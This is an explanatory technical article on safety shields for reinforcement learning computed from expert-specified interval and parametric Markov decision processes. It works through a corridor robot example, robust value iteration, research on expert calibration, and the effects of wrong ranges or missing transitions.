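# Safety shields for reinforcement learning that start from expert-specified interval and parametric Markov decision processes

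## What are shields, interval models and parametric models?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and over many runs the agent learns which behaviour collects the most reward. To learn, it must try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and on a drone or warehouse robot some of those actions cause a crash. A shield restricts the agent, in each state, to actions that are safe enough under a model of the environment. It can stay in place after training.

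The model requires exact probabilities that people rarely know, such as how likely a gust is to push the drone into a wall. An engineer can often still give a range for each probability, which leads to an interval model, or say that the same unknown wind strength applies across the whole map, which leads to a parametric model. A shield can do its calculation with either model, but it has to allow for every value the model leaves open.

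### A robot in a corridor

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a starting state $s_0$ and a transition function $T$. The value $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each state and action, these probabilities sum to one over all $s'$. They depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Learning also requires a reward function, but the safety calculation can ignore it.

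A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind maps each state to one action, while more general ones can depend on the history of the run or choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every event in the model, such as a crash within twenty steps, has a definite probability.

Take a robot that has to cross a corridor of ten cells. In each cell it goes fast or slow. Either kind of step normally carries it to the next cell (or, from the tenth, out at the far end), and either can slip. A slip drops the robot into a pit and ends the run. Fast steps earn more reward, and at most 5% of runs may end in the pit. The robot does not know how often it slips. An expert has given ranges, and the true values, which are the same in all ten cells, happen to lie inside them:

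| Step | Expert's range for the chance of a slip | True chance, unknown to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Slow | 0.0001 to 0.002 | 0.0005 |

The corridor MDP has twelve states (ten cells, the exit and the pit) and two actions. Every step leads either onward or into the pit. The graph, meaning the list of possible transitions, is known, but the transition probabilities are uncertain.

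### Writing down what "safe" means

Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and machines, write safety requirements in temporal logic. The most common version, linear temporal logic, adds time operators to "and", "or" and "not": **X** for "in the next step", **F** for "eventually", **G** for "always" and **U** for "until". "Never enter the pit" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{pit}$. Adding a threshold turns the formula into a requirement on its probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) writes the 5% limit on the corridor as $\mathbb{P}_{\geq 0.95}(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{pit})$. A policy meets this requirement if its probability of never entering the pit is at least 0.95.

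Shields mostly deal with safety formulas, which have the property that if a run breaks the formula, some finite part of the run is enough to prove it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. The valve rule concerns a stretch of time rather than a single moment, so the modeller adds a counter to the state that records how long the valve has been open, and marks as bad any state in which it closes too early. The same method works for every safety formula, so a shield only ever needs to keep the agent out of bad states.

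For tasks that end, the natural safety requirement is "no unsafe state until the target", which *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses. Tasks without an end need a time limit. If the risk at every step stays above some fixed positive level, however small, an endless run is certain to fail eventually, and no policy could meet any threshold. A shield designer therefore often counts only the next $h$ steps, where $h$ might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. The corridor doesn't have this problem because a run lasts at most ten steps.

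### What a shield does and why it needs probabilities

A shield is a function from states to sets of allowed actions. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any choice outside the list with a safe one. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by several of the method's developers, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note that pre-shielding is simple when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, while post-shielding fits almost any algorithm but can confuse the learner about which action earned which reward. In either case, a good shield interferes as little as possible, because an agent whose every action is blocked is safe but useless.

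A shield can work without probabilities. The designer treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any outcome the graph permits, and the shield allows an action only if the agent can stay out of bad states whatever the opponent does. This gives an absolute guarantee, but it fails in the corridor because both slow and fast steps can slip. A shield that tolerates no risk would have to forbid both, leaving the robot without a permitted move in the first cell. Distinguishing the two steps requires knowing that one slips less often than the other, and enforcing a 5% limit requires knowing roughly how often each slips.

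Koenighofer and colleagues show the difference on a small simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings. In each cell of the map, the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shield was given this exact probability. With no tolerance for risk over the next twenty steps, the shield sent the drone the long way round a building. With a tolerance of 3% or 5%, it let the drone pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. The agents with some tolerance learned faster and ended with a higher reward than both the agent with the strict shield and the agent with no shield. This is only one toy map, but the mechanism of using probabilities to distinguish unlikely dangers from likely ones is fairly general.

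The guarantee now holds only as far as the model is accurate. If the wind displaces the drone more often than the model allows, the shield will approve routes that are too risky, and nothing in its calculation will reveal the error. This is a slightly smaller problem because the model need only cover what affects safety. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, left rewards and other irrelevant detail out of their models of an arcade game and a warehouse, which made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. An expert therefore has fewer numbers to supply for a shield.

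### Interval MDPs and parametric MDPs

An interval MDP keeps the states, actions and graph of an ordinary MDP and replaces each transition probability by a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$. A transition function $T$ is admissible if, for every state $s$ and action $a$, it obeys both of these conditions:

$$\ell(s,a,s') \leq T(s,a,s') \leq u(s,a,s') \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') = 1.$$

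For a fast step in the corridor, the probability of falling into the pit lies in [0.001, 0.02], so the probability of reaching the next cell lies in [0.98, 0.999]. The two must sum to 1, so if the probability of falling is 0.02, the probability of advancing is exactly 0.98. With more than two outcomes, this constraint can exclude values that the intervals seem to allow. For example, if an action has three possible outcomes and an expert gives each the range 0.1 to 0.9, none can have a probability above 0.8, because the other two need at least 0.1 each.

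PRISM, a widely used program that computes the probability that a temporal-logic formula holds in a model, accepts such ranges. The modeller writes an interval such as [0.8, 0.9] in place of an exact probability, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains. The intervals need not come from data. In PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone*, the wind can disturb a move in three ways, each with a probability of 0.1 plus or minus a margin. The modeller sets the margin by hand, making it larger toward the right-hand edge of the map, where they know less about the wind.

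Nearly all of this work requires an interval's lower bound to be positive unless the transition is impossible, in which case both bounds are zero. Otherwise the model would leave open whether the transition exists, and many calculations on temporal-logic formulas depend on that. The usual remedy is to set a tiny positive lower bound, such as 0.0001 in the drone tutorial. Someone must therefore know in advance which transitions are possible, even if nobody knows their probabilities.

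A parametric MDP replaces the numerical transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP with formulas containing a few unknown constants, called parameters. Every permitted choice of parameter values must yield valid probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover whose controller sends commands over two unreliable satellite channels, whose reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown. At each position, the command gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and depend on the position. The model therefore has only two unknowns, even if it has many positions.

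The corridor can be written as an interval model with twenty unknown slip probabilities, one for each cell and kind of step, each with its own range. It can also be written as a parametric model with only two, $p$ for a fast step and $q$ for a slow one. In every cell, a fast step then leads to the pit with probability $p$ and onward with probability $1-p$. The expert's ranges become bounds on $p$ and $q$. The parametric model adds the assumption that the floor is equally slippery along the whole corridor.

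Both models are special cases of the robust MDP, in which the transition function is known only to belong to a set of candidates, called the uncertainty set. For an interval MDP, this set contains every function that satisfies the two conditions above. For a parametric MDP with bounded parameters, it contains every function produced by permitted parameter values. Another common kind of uncertainty set limits the total deviation of an action's probabilities from a best estimate. Many papers call robust MDPs "uncertain MDPs".

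Suilen, Badings and colleagues explain in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the classic problem for parametric models is to find parameter values for which a requirement holds under every policy. Shielding is the opposite problem, in which the parameter values are fixed and the agent must choose actions that remain safe for every value still considered possible.

### Reasoning with a set of models

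To make sure that a guarantee covers every model in a set, researchers imagine an opponent, the adversary, who sets the probabilities. The agent chooses an action, the adversary chooses a transition distribution for it from the uncertainty set, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. When the corridor robot goes fast in the fourth cell, the adversary may give that step any slip chance from 0.001 to 0.02. Much of the literature calls the adversary "nature", which may mislead, since the environment is not assumed to be hostile. A policy meets a requirement on a robust MDP if it meets the requirement against every possible adversary.

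The worst-case value of a state is the probability of staying safe when the agent plays as safely as it can and the adversary picks the least favourable probabilities. The best-case value assumes that the adversary picks the most favourable ones instead. For a safety formula $\varphi$ and an uncertainty set $\mathcal{T}$ these are

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\ \Pr\nolimits_T^{\pi}(\varphi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\ \Pr\nolimits_T^{\pi}(\varphi),$$

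where $\pi$ ranges over policies. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* section on properties gives the corresponding queries the names Pmaxmin and Pmaxmax. The gap between the two can decide whether an action is available at all. In an example from Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A shield that uses the worst case blocks the action and a shield that uses the best case allows it, although both work from the same model.

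Coverage is the condition that the true probabilities lie inside the uncertainty set. If it holds, the true model is one the adversary could have chosen, so a policy is at least as safe in reality as its worst-case value indicates. If it fails, there is no such guarantee. The corridor has coverage, since 0.004 and 0.0005 both fall within the expert's ranges, but the robot cannot verify this. When the ranges come from data, statistical methods can bound the probability of coverage. Galesloot and colleagues, for example, build their intervals so that all the true probabilities fall inside with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Ranges given by an expert do not have such a bound.

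An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary may choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. Interval MDPs always have rectangular sets. In the interval version of the corridor, the adversary may set the slip chance of a fast step to 0.02 in the third cell and 0.001 in the fourth. In the parametric version it must use one $p$ for the whole corridor, which ties the cells together, so the set is not rectangular. Ties can also be narrower. Suilen and colleagues describe a model in which one action always has twice the chance of a given outcome that another action has in the same state. Rectangular sets allow each state and action to be handled separately, which makes the worst case of an interval MDP quick to compute, whereas sets with ties are hard to solve in general. Dropping the ties is always permissible because the larger rectangular set still contains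 every candidate in the original, but it also lets the adversary choose combinations that cannot occur.

### Where the ideas come from

Formal methods researchers used imprecise probabilities well before they used shields. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (1991), Jonsson and Larsen labelled the transitions of a system with sets of allowed probabilities, so that one specification described a family of processes. They were interested in the reliability of concurrent and distributed systems, and their model had no agent choosing actions. Operations researchers, meanwhile, applied imprecise probabilities to decision problems. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib described the unknown probabilities by linear inequalities and computed the strategy with the best worst case. They thought this format suited statistical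 confidence limits and also "natural language statements of likelihood", which are close to what an expert offers.

The standard treatment of the interval version in artificial intelligence is Givan, Leach and Dean's *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). Their models put upper and lower bounds on transition probabilities and rewards, and each state has an interval of values instead of a single value. They intended the models partly for cases where no one knows which values within the bounds are more likely, and they defined both a pessimistic and an optimistic notion of the best policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui treated more general uncertainty sets in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). They noted that the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to errors in its transition probabilities, and showed that for well-chosen sets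 the worst-case calculation takes almost no more computation than the ordinary one. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time even when the level of uncertainty was only a crude guess.

Shields originated separately, when Bloem and colleagues proposed them in 2015 to correct faulty outputs as they occur in reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017, with shields that gave absolute guarantees computed from a temporal-logic formula and a coarse model of the environment. Jansen and colleagues, in work first posted in 2018, let the shield tolerate some risk. The shield blocked an action if that action's chance of leading to a violation was more than a set multiple of the safest available action's chance. They estimated how the other moving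 agents behave by counting observed moves, and treated the resulting frequencies as exact.

Recent work has combined the two lines of research. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues computed shields from interval MDPs built on a fixed set of recorded data, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did so for robust MDPs more generally, and Brorholt and colleagues recomputed the shield from fresh intervals while the agent was still learning. All three groups obtained their probability ranges from samples. In Galesloot's and Brorholt's work, people supplied the model's graph and a list of unsafe states, but no transition probabilities.

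## What can an expert supply, and what happens if the expert is wrong?

In the corridor example, the expert gave two ranges, one for fast steps and one for slow steps. A shield also needs someone to declare the pit unsafe and someone to list where a step can lead, which in the corridor is the next cell or the pit. An expert may know a formula that links transitions, such as one slip chance for the whole floor, or have a view on how many observations their ranges are worth. Mistakes in some of these inputs do far more damage than mistakes in others.

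### What the published methods take from people

Unsafe states are the easiest to supply, because they depend only on what people want to avoid. An expert needs to know more to supply the graph, which describes what the environment can do.

Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues both take the graph from people. Brorholt and colleagues consider this much more realistic than requiring exact probabilities, and often it is. A map shows which cells border each other, so an engineer can list where a drone might drift without knowing how often it does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran their experiments both with the graph and without it, in the second case replacing it with a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

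Published methods require much less numerical input. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes how to learn an interval MDP from observed runs, with a usable policy whenever the learning stops. The method requires the graph, including which transitions are certain to happen. Every other transition starts with the range $[\varepsilon, 1-\varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ was 0.0001 in the paper's experiments. In the corridor, a fast step and a slow step would both start with a slip chance between 0.0001 and 0.9999. The method accepts any better starting ranges that fit the graph, so an expert could enter 0.001 to 0.02 for a fast step.

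Each starting range also has a strength, given as the smallest and largest number of observations it should count for. The default is 5 to 10. Suilen's group tried other strengths on a grid world and saw little difference, but the choice probably matters more for rare dangers. The robot would have to take about 150 fast steps without slipping to show, at 95% confidence, that a fast step slips at most 2% of the time. If the expert's range has a strength of only 5 to 10, a single slip in the first ten steps raises its upper limit from 2% to about 7%. With a strength of 150, the same slip raises the limit only to 2.5%. A higher strength therefore helps when the expert is right, but a wrong range then takes longer to correct.

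An expert's opinion can also be a probability distribution over the transition probabilities. Russel and Petrik use this approach for robust MDPs in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), since domain knowledge is often available. In their running example, the starting opinion counts as one observation of each of three outcomes. Ten real observations, split 3, 2 and 5, then raise the counts to 4, 3 and 6. Their uncertainty sets are much smaller than those from the usual statistical bounds, but their guarantee depends on the starting distribution being reasonable.

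A formula that links transition probabilities can be more useful than separate ranges. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a drone that the wind may push left or right into an obstacle, but is unlikely to push both ways. Separate intervals let the adversary do both, which makes the policy very conservative. But if the formula is wrong, the error affects every state it covers.

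No published shield seems to start from numerical ranges supplied by a person. Brorholt and colleagues come closest, because their default method uses the update rule of Suilen's group, which would accept an expert's ranges unchanged. However, they left the effect of different priors to future research. The hand-set margins in PRISM's drone tutorial are used to analyse the model, not to build a shield. Predicting how a shield would perform with an expert's numbers therefore requires combining the theory of shields with what psychologists and risk analysts know about experts.

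### How analysts ask for ranges

Risk analysts call the formal procedure expert elicitation. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* describes two common question formats. In the three-step format, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, usually for a confidence level the analyst has fixed, such as 80%. In the four-step format, the expert gives the same three numbers without a fixed level, then states how confident they are that the interval contains the true value.

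When the unknown quantity is itself a probability, as it is for every transition in an MDP, an expert using the three-step format gives bounds without a confidence level, so the shield's designer doesn't know how likely the range is to hold. One way around this is to ask the expert for a count instead, such as how many of the next 10,000 fast steps will end in a slip. The expert can attach a confidence level to that answer.

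The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") asks a group of experts such questions twice. Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses everyone's answers, each expert revises their own in private, and the analyst combines the revised answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* applies it to natural resource management, using the four-step format. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials on rare diseases, recommends showing the first-round answers without names, so that seniority and reputation carry less weight. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), common in health research, instead ends with the group agreeing on one distribution.

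In Roger Cooke's "classical model", the analyst includes calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. Hemming, a conservation scientist, has shown how to add these weights to IDEA.

Eliciting expert judgments and testing their calibration takes work. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* reports a two-day workshop with 18 experts and 15 calibration questions, for a model of how *Bonamia ostreae*, a parasite of oysters, spreads. Two specialists on the parasite could not answer the calibration questions because they had helped to write them. Fifteen questions will usually expose an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time, but they often miss milder overconfidence. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time will still capture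 it on at least 12 of the 15 questions about two times in three, and a perfectly calibrated expert will do so nearly always.

Questioning an expert this way is impractical for an MDP with thousands of transitions, unless a formula reduces the number of unknowns. The corridor needs two questions if the floor is uniform and twenty if it isn't. The answers for one action must also be consistent. If an expert gives each of an action's three possible outcomes an upper limit of 0.3, the probabilities can add up to at most 0.9, so no valid distribution satisfies the limits.

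### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Psychologists judge intervals by their hit rate, the share that contain the true value. If an expert is well calibrated, 90% of their 90% intervals contain it. The first four rows below are earlier results collected in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). The last row comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which used the four-step format.

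| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Share that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical participants, mostly students | 90% | 30–60% |
| Professionals in advertising, petroleum, money management and other fields | 90% or 95% | 40–60% |
| Forecasters of exchange rates, experts and novices alike | 90% | 40–56% |
| Auditors, after detailed training in probability | 98% | 93% |
| Experts in public health and ecology, four-step format | 80% | 68% |

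McKenzie and colleagues also tested directly whether expertise helps. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. All participants gave 90% intervals after being warned to expect about four misses. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

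Experts give narrower ranges than novices, but their ranges are no more likely to contain the true values. This is a problem for shields because a narrower range lets the shield allow more actions.

The format of the question seems to help more. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious diseases or the size of marine invertebrate populations. On average the hit rate fell 11.9 percentage points short of the stated confidence (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3), a much smaller gap than in earlier work. The auditors' result is consistent with this, but they also had training and a chance to revise their answers, so it is hard to say what helped. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked how likely each bin was to contain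 the truth. This worked better than asking for a 90% interval, and participants who had done it once later considered a wider range of values when they gave ordinary intervals. An analyst can also correct the answers afterwards. Clemen and Lichtendahl's *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (2002) proposed a statistical model for adjusting distributions that are too narrow.

These studies concerned things like exchange rates, account balances and disease rates, so the figures may not carry over to an engineer who works with the same robot every day. Only some misses are dangerous. If a fast step slips less often than the expert's lower limit, the shield is merely too strict. But the guarantee needs all the ranges to hold together. If each range holds 68% of the time, independently of the others, both of the corridor's ranges hold together 46% of the time, and twenty ranges hold together less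 than once in a thousand times. One expert's errors would not be independent, so the real figure is probably better, but still not good enough for a guarantee.

Statistical methods limit the overall error by splitting the permitted error among all the transitions, which makes every range wider. An expert who gave twenty ranges would need 99.75% confidence in each to reach 95% overall by the same method. Even the trained auditors gave ranges that missed the true value 7% of the time, when they claimed a miss rate of 2%.

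### When a range misses the truth

Suppose the expert had said that a fast step slips at most 0.005 of the time, while the true chance is 0.03. The worst case in the model is then a slip chance of 0.005 in every cell, and ten fast steps end in the pit with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{10} \approx 4.9\%.$$

This is below the limit of 5%, so the shield permits all ten. The true risk is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

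A shield with the right number would let the robot go fast in only one cell out of ten, since two fast and eight slow steps already carry a risk of about 6%. When the risks are small, the true risk exceeds the calculated one by nearly the same factor as the true slip chance exceeds the expert's limit. Training can make the error worse because fast steps earn more reward. Unless a fall carries a large penalty, the agent learns to take the steps whose danger the shield underestimates.

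If the expert's ranges miss the true probabilities, coverage has failed and no guarantee applies. Nobody seems to have tested a shield with a wrong expert, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran a similar experiment. As a baseline, they computed shields from point estimates, which are ranges of zero width and so nearly always miss the truth by a little. They used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. At small and moderate sample sizes, the point-estimate shields frequently fell short of the required safety level, while the shields with ranges met it. The agent often earned strong rewards even when the point-estimate shields fell short, so a high reward doesn't show that a shield's numbers are right.

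Later data can expose an expert's error, and the update rule of Suilen's group moves a range when the observed frequencies lie outside it. In the corridor, though, the agent can only collect the data needed to correct the upper limit by falling into the pit.

### When a transition is missing from the model

If the expert leaves a transition out of the graph, every candidate in the uncertainty set gives it probability zero, so the adversary can never choose it. Suppose the expert thinks slow steps never slip and lists only "next cell" as their outcome. The error is small for one crossing, because ten slow steps fail only 0.5% of the time. But if the robot patrols the corridor a thousand times at slow speed, the calculated risk is still zero, while the true risk is $1 - 0.9995^{10000}$, or about 99%. If the expert had listed the slip with an upper limit of 0.00001, which is fifty times too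 low, the calculated risk would be about 10% and would rise with every further crossing. The designer could then see that long patrols are dangerous.

The difference matters most on endless tasks, where even a tiny repeated risk is certain to cause a failure eventually, while a zero risk never does. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that no finite run of tails can show whether a coin can land heads. With a time limit, a missing transition of probability $q$ adds at most about $hq$ to the risk over $h$ steps, which is negligible if $q$ is tiny. But an expert can also overlook a common transition, such as a wet patch that sends one step in ten into the pit, and then nothing in the model limits the damage.

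A missing transition is also harder to repair, because the methods that require the graph compute ranges only for the listed transitions. When the robot slips where the model includes no slip, the observation contradicts the model, and the update rule has no range to adjust.

Each listed transition has a tiny positive lower bound on its probability, which Brorholt and colleagues set as low as $10^{-8}$ for their statistical intervals. The bound keeps the transition possible throughout the uncertainty set, even if the data contain no example of it, and the update rule of Suilen's group never lets the bound fall to zero. An expert who is unsure whether a transition is possible should therefore list it. If it turns out to be impossible and leads somewhere dangerous, the shield is slightly too strict. Wrongly listing a transition can do more harm if it leads to safety. For example, a positive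 lower bound on a stuck robot's chance of freeing itself implies that the robot will certainly get free given enough time.

The lower bound does not help with transitions that nobody listed. If the graph is unknown, the remedy is to assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Not seeing a transition after enough tries is then evidence that it does not exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the statistical lower bounds on the probabilities of all the next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds $1 - p_{\min}$, they can rule out any other next state, except for the small probability of error built into the bounds. Kueffner and colleagues note that with neither the graph nor a minimum probability, guarantees for tasks without a time limit are impossible in general.

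The assumption is common, and *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) still uses it. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), call it relatively light in many realistic cases. People typically know bounds on the rates of chemical reactions, and the minimum is easy to work out from the code of a model written in PRISM's language. The corridor is not much like either case, because the minimum there is the probability of the event that the expert has seen least.

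A slow step slips with probability 0.0005, so a correct $p_{\min}$ can be no higher than that. At a 5% error level, the test then needs about 7,400 slow steps from a single cell before it can rule out a further outcome. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) describes a procedure that sends the agent to each state and repeats each action there until it reaches the required count. Training a real robot this way would mean taking thousands of steps whose safety is still in doubt. If the expert carelessly sets $p_{\min}$ to 0.01, the test needs only about 370 steps, and the robot would get through those without a slip 83% of the time. The test would then remove the slip from the graph, and the shield would treat slow steps as perfectly safe.

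## How does an interval model decide which actions to block?

An interval model gives probability ranges for single steps, but a shield must account for everything that may follow an action. A fast step in the corridor's first cell is risky because the robot may slip immediately and because nine more steps follow. The usual way to combine these risks is to calculate backwards from the end of the task, assuming the worst probabilities in the ranges at every step.

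### Calculating backwards from the end

Suppose the robot always goes slow. In the tenth cell it has one step left, and the expert puts the chance of a slip at no more than 0.002, so the robot gets out with probability at least 0.998. In the ninth cell it has two steps left, and the lower bound is $0.998^2$, or about 0.996. In the first cell it has ten steps left, and the lower bound is $0.998^{10}$, or about 0.980.

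The general calculation also has to choose among actions and handle steps with many outcomes. Let $V_k(s)$ be the worst-case probability of staying safe for the next $k$ steps from state $s$. An unsafe state has the value 0 throughout, and a safe state starts with $V_0(s) = 1$. For every safe state and every $k$ from 1 upwards,

$$Q_k(s,a) = \min_{T(s,a,\cdot)\,\in\,\mathcal{T}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s'), \qquad V_k(s) = \max_{a}\ Q_k(s,a).$$

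$\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that the ranges allow for action $a$ in state $s$. The sum averages the safety of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The minimum is the adversary's choice of those probabilities, and the maximum is the agent's choice of action. $Q_k(s,a)$ is therefore the worst-case safety of taking $a$ now and acting as safely as possible for the other $k-1$ steps. This is the robust Bellman equation, and repeating it for $k = 1, 2, \dots$ up to the time limit $h$ is robust value iteration. With exact probabilities, the minimum disappears, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation.

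Interval models are rectangular, so the adversary can solve each minimum separately. When a run returns to a state, the adversary may either have to repeat its earlier choice or be free to choose again. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Garud Iyengar that both versions give a rectangular model the same worst-case value when policies do not depend on the past. With a time limit the values can differ, but letting the adversary choose again can only lower the calculated safety, so the shield errs towards caution.

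For tasks that end at a target, Galesloot and colleagues give target states the value 1 and unsafe states the value 0, then look for values that the equation leaves unchanged. If all other states start at 0, the values approach the answer from below, so stopping early makes the shield too strict, never too lenient. To decide when to stop, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, also iterate a second set of values downwards from 1. In one of their small examples, the upper value stays at 1 while the lower one settles at 0.1, so they shrink the upper values slightly in each round until the two sets meet. They return the lower set and prove that it never exceeds the true worst-case value.

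Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write the same equation for risk instead of safety. Unsafe states have the value 1, the agent minimises the risk and the adversary maximises it. In this form, a designer can bound the risk without solving the equation exactly. If the designer guesses a risk for every state, and applying the equation once raises none of the guesses, then every guess is an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

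### How the adversary picks the probabilities

Each minimum is a small optimisation problem, and for intervals a simple procedure solves it. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, a software package for interval models, trace it to *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*. It has three steps:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, from least safe to safest.
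2. Give each next state its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds. The least safe state receives it first, up to its upper bound, then the next least safe, until nothing is left.

This works whenever the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

In the corridor a step has only two outcomes, so the adversary simply gives the pit its upper bound. A third outcome makes the procedure more interesting. Suppose a step could also leave the robot skidding at the edge of the pit, from where its chance of staying safe is 0.90, compared with 0.99 from the middle of the next cell. An expert gives these ranges:

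| Next state | Value | Range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | 0 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Edge | 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Middle of next cell | 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to hand out. The pit takes 0.04 and reaches its upper bound. The edge has room for 0.30 but only 0.25 remains, so it ends at 0.35, and the middle stays at its lower bound. The worst-case safety of the step is

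$$0.05 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.99 = 0.909.$$

No other permitted distribution gives a lower figure, because any change would have to move probability from a less safe state to a safer one. The edge's probability is at neither of its bounds, so the designer cannot find the worst case by picking an end of each range in advance. The order of the states can also change between rounds of value iteration as their values change, so the program sorts them again each round.

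With a time limit, the procedure works unchanged when a lower bound is zero. Without a time limit, a zero lower bound can change the answer completely, because the adversary can choose 0 at every try and keep a gate on the robot's route shut forever. Bahmani's group calls an interval model stable if every transition either has a positive lower bound or is impossible. In a stable model, a program can use the graph alone to find the states from which success is certain, as in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable model, the adversary can delete transitions, so requirements that go beyond reaching a target or avoiding bad states need more elaborate methods.

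### The threshold shield

The shield now has a worst-case safety figure for every action in every state and has to turn it into a list of allowed actions. Brorholt and colleagues give the clearest definition. The designer chooses a tolerated risk $\theta$, a margin $\kappa$ and a number of steps $h$ to look ahead. In state $s$ the shield allows

$$\{a : Q_h(s,a) \geq 1-\theta\} \quad \text{if any action qualifies, and otherwise} \quad \{a : Q_h(s,a) \geq \max_{a'} Q_h(s,a') - \kappa\}.$$

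The shield should be applying the $\theta$ rule most of the time. The $\kappa$ rule is a fallback for states in which every action looks too risky, where the agent would otherwise have no permitted move.

In the corridor, $\theta$ is 5%. A fast step in the first cell, followed by nine slow ones, has a worst-case probability of staying safe of $0.98 \times 0.998^9 \approx 0.9625$, or a risk of about 3.75%. The risk of going fast falls as fewer steps remain, reaching 2% in the tenth cell. The shield therefore allows both speeds in every cell. If the limit were 3%, it would block fast steps only in the first four cells.

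Jansen and colleagues instead limit each action's risk relative to the lowest risk available in that state. With the corridor's worst-case risks and a limit of twice the lowest risk, the robot could go fast only in the first two cells. In those cells, the slow steps still to come make up much of the risk, so one fast step does not double it. In the tenth cell, a fast step is ten times as risky as a slow one. The researchers chose a relative limit because in some states every action carries a large risk, and a relative limit always leaves at least one action available. But it forbids even a tiny risk where a risk-free action exists, and where the safest action fails 30% of the time, it would allow one that fails 60% of the time.

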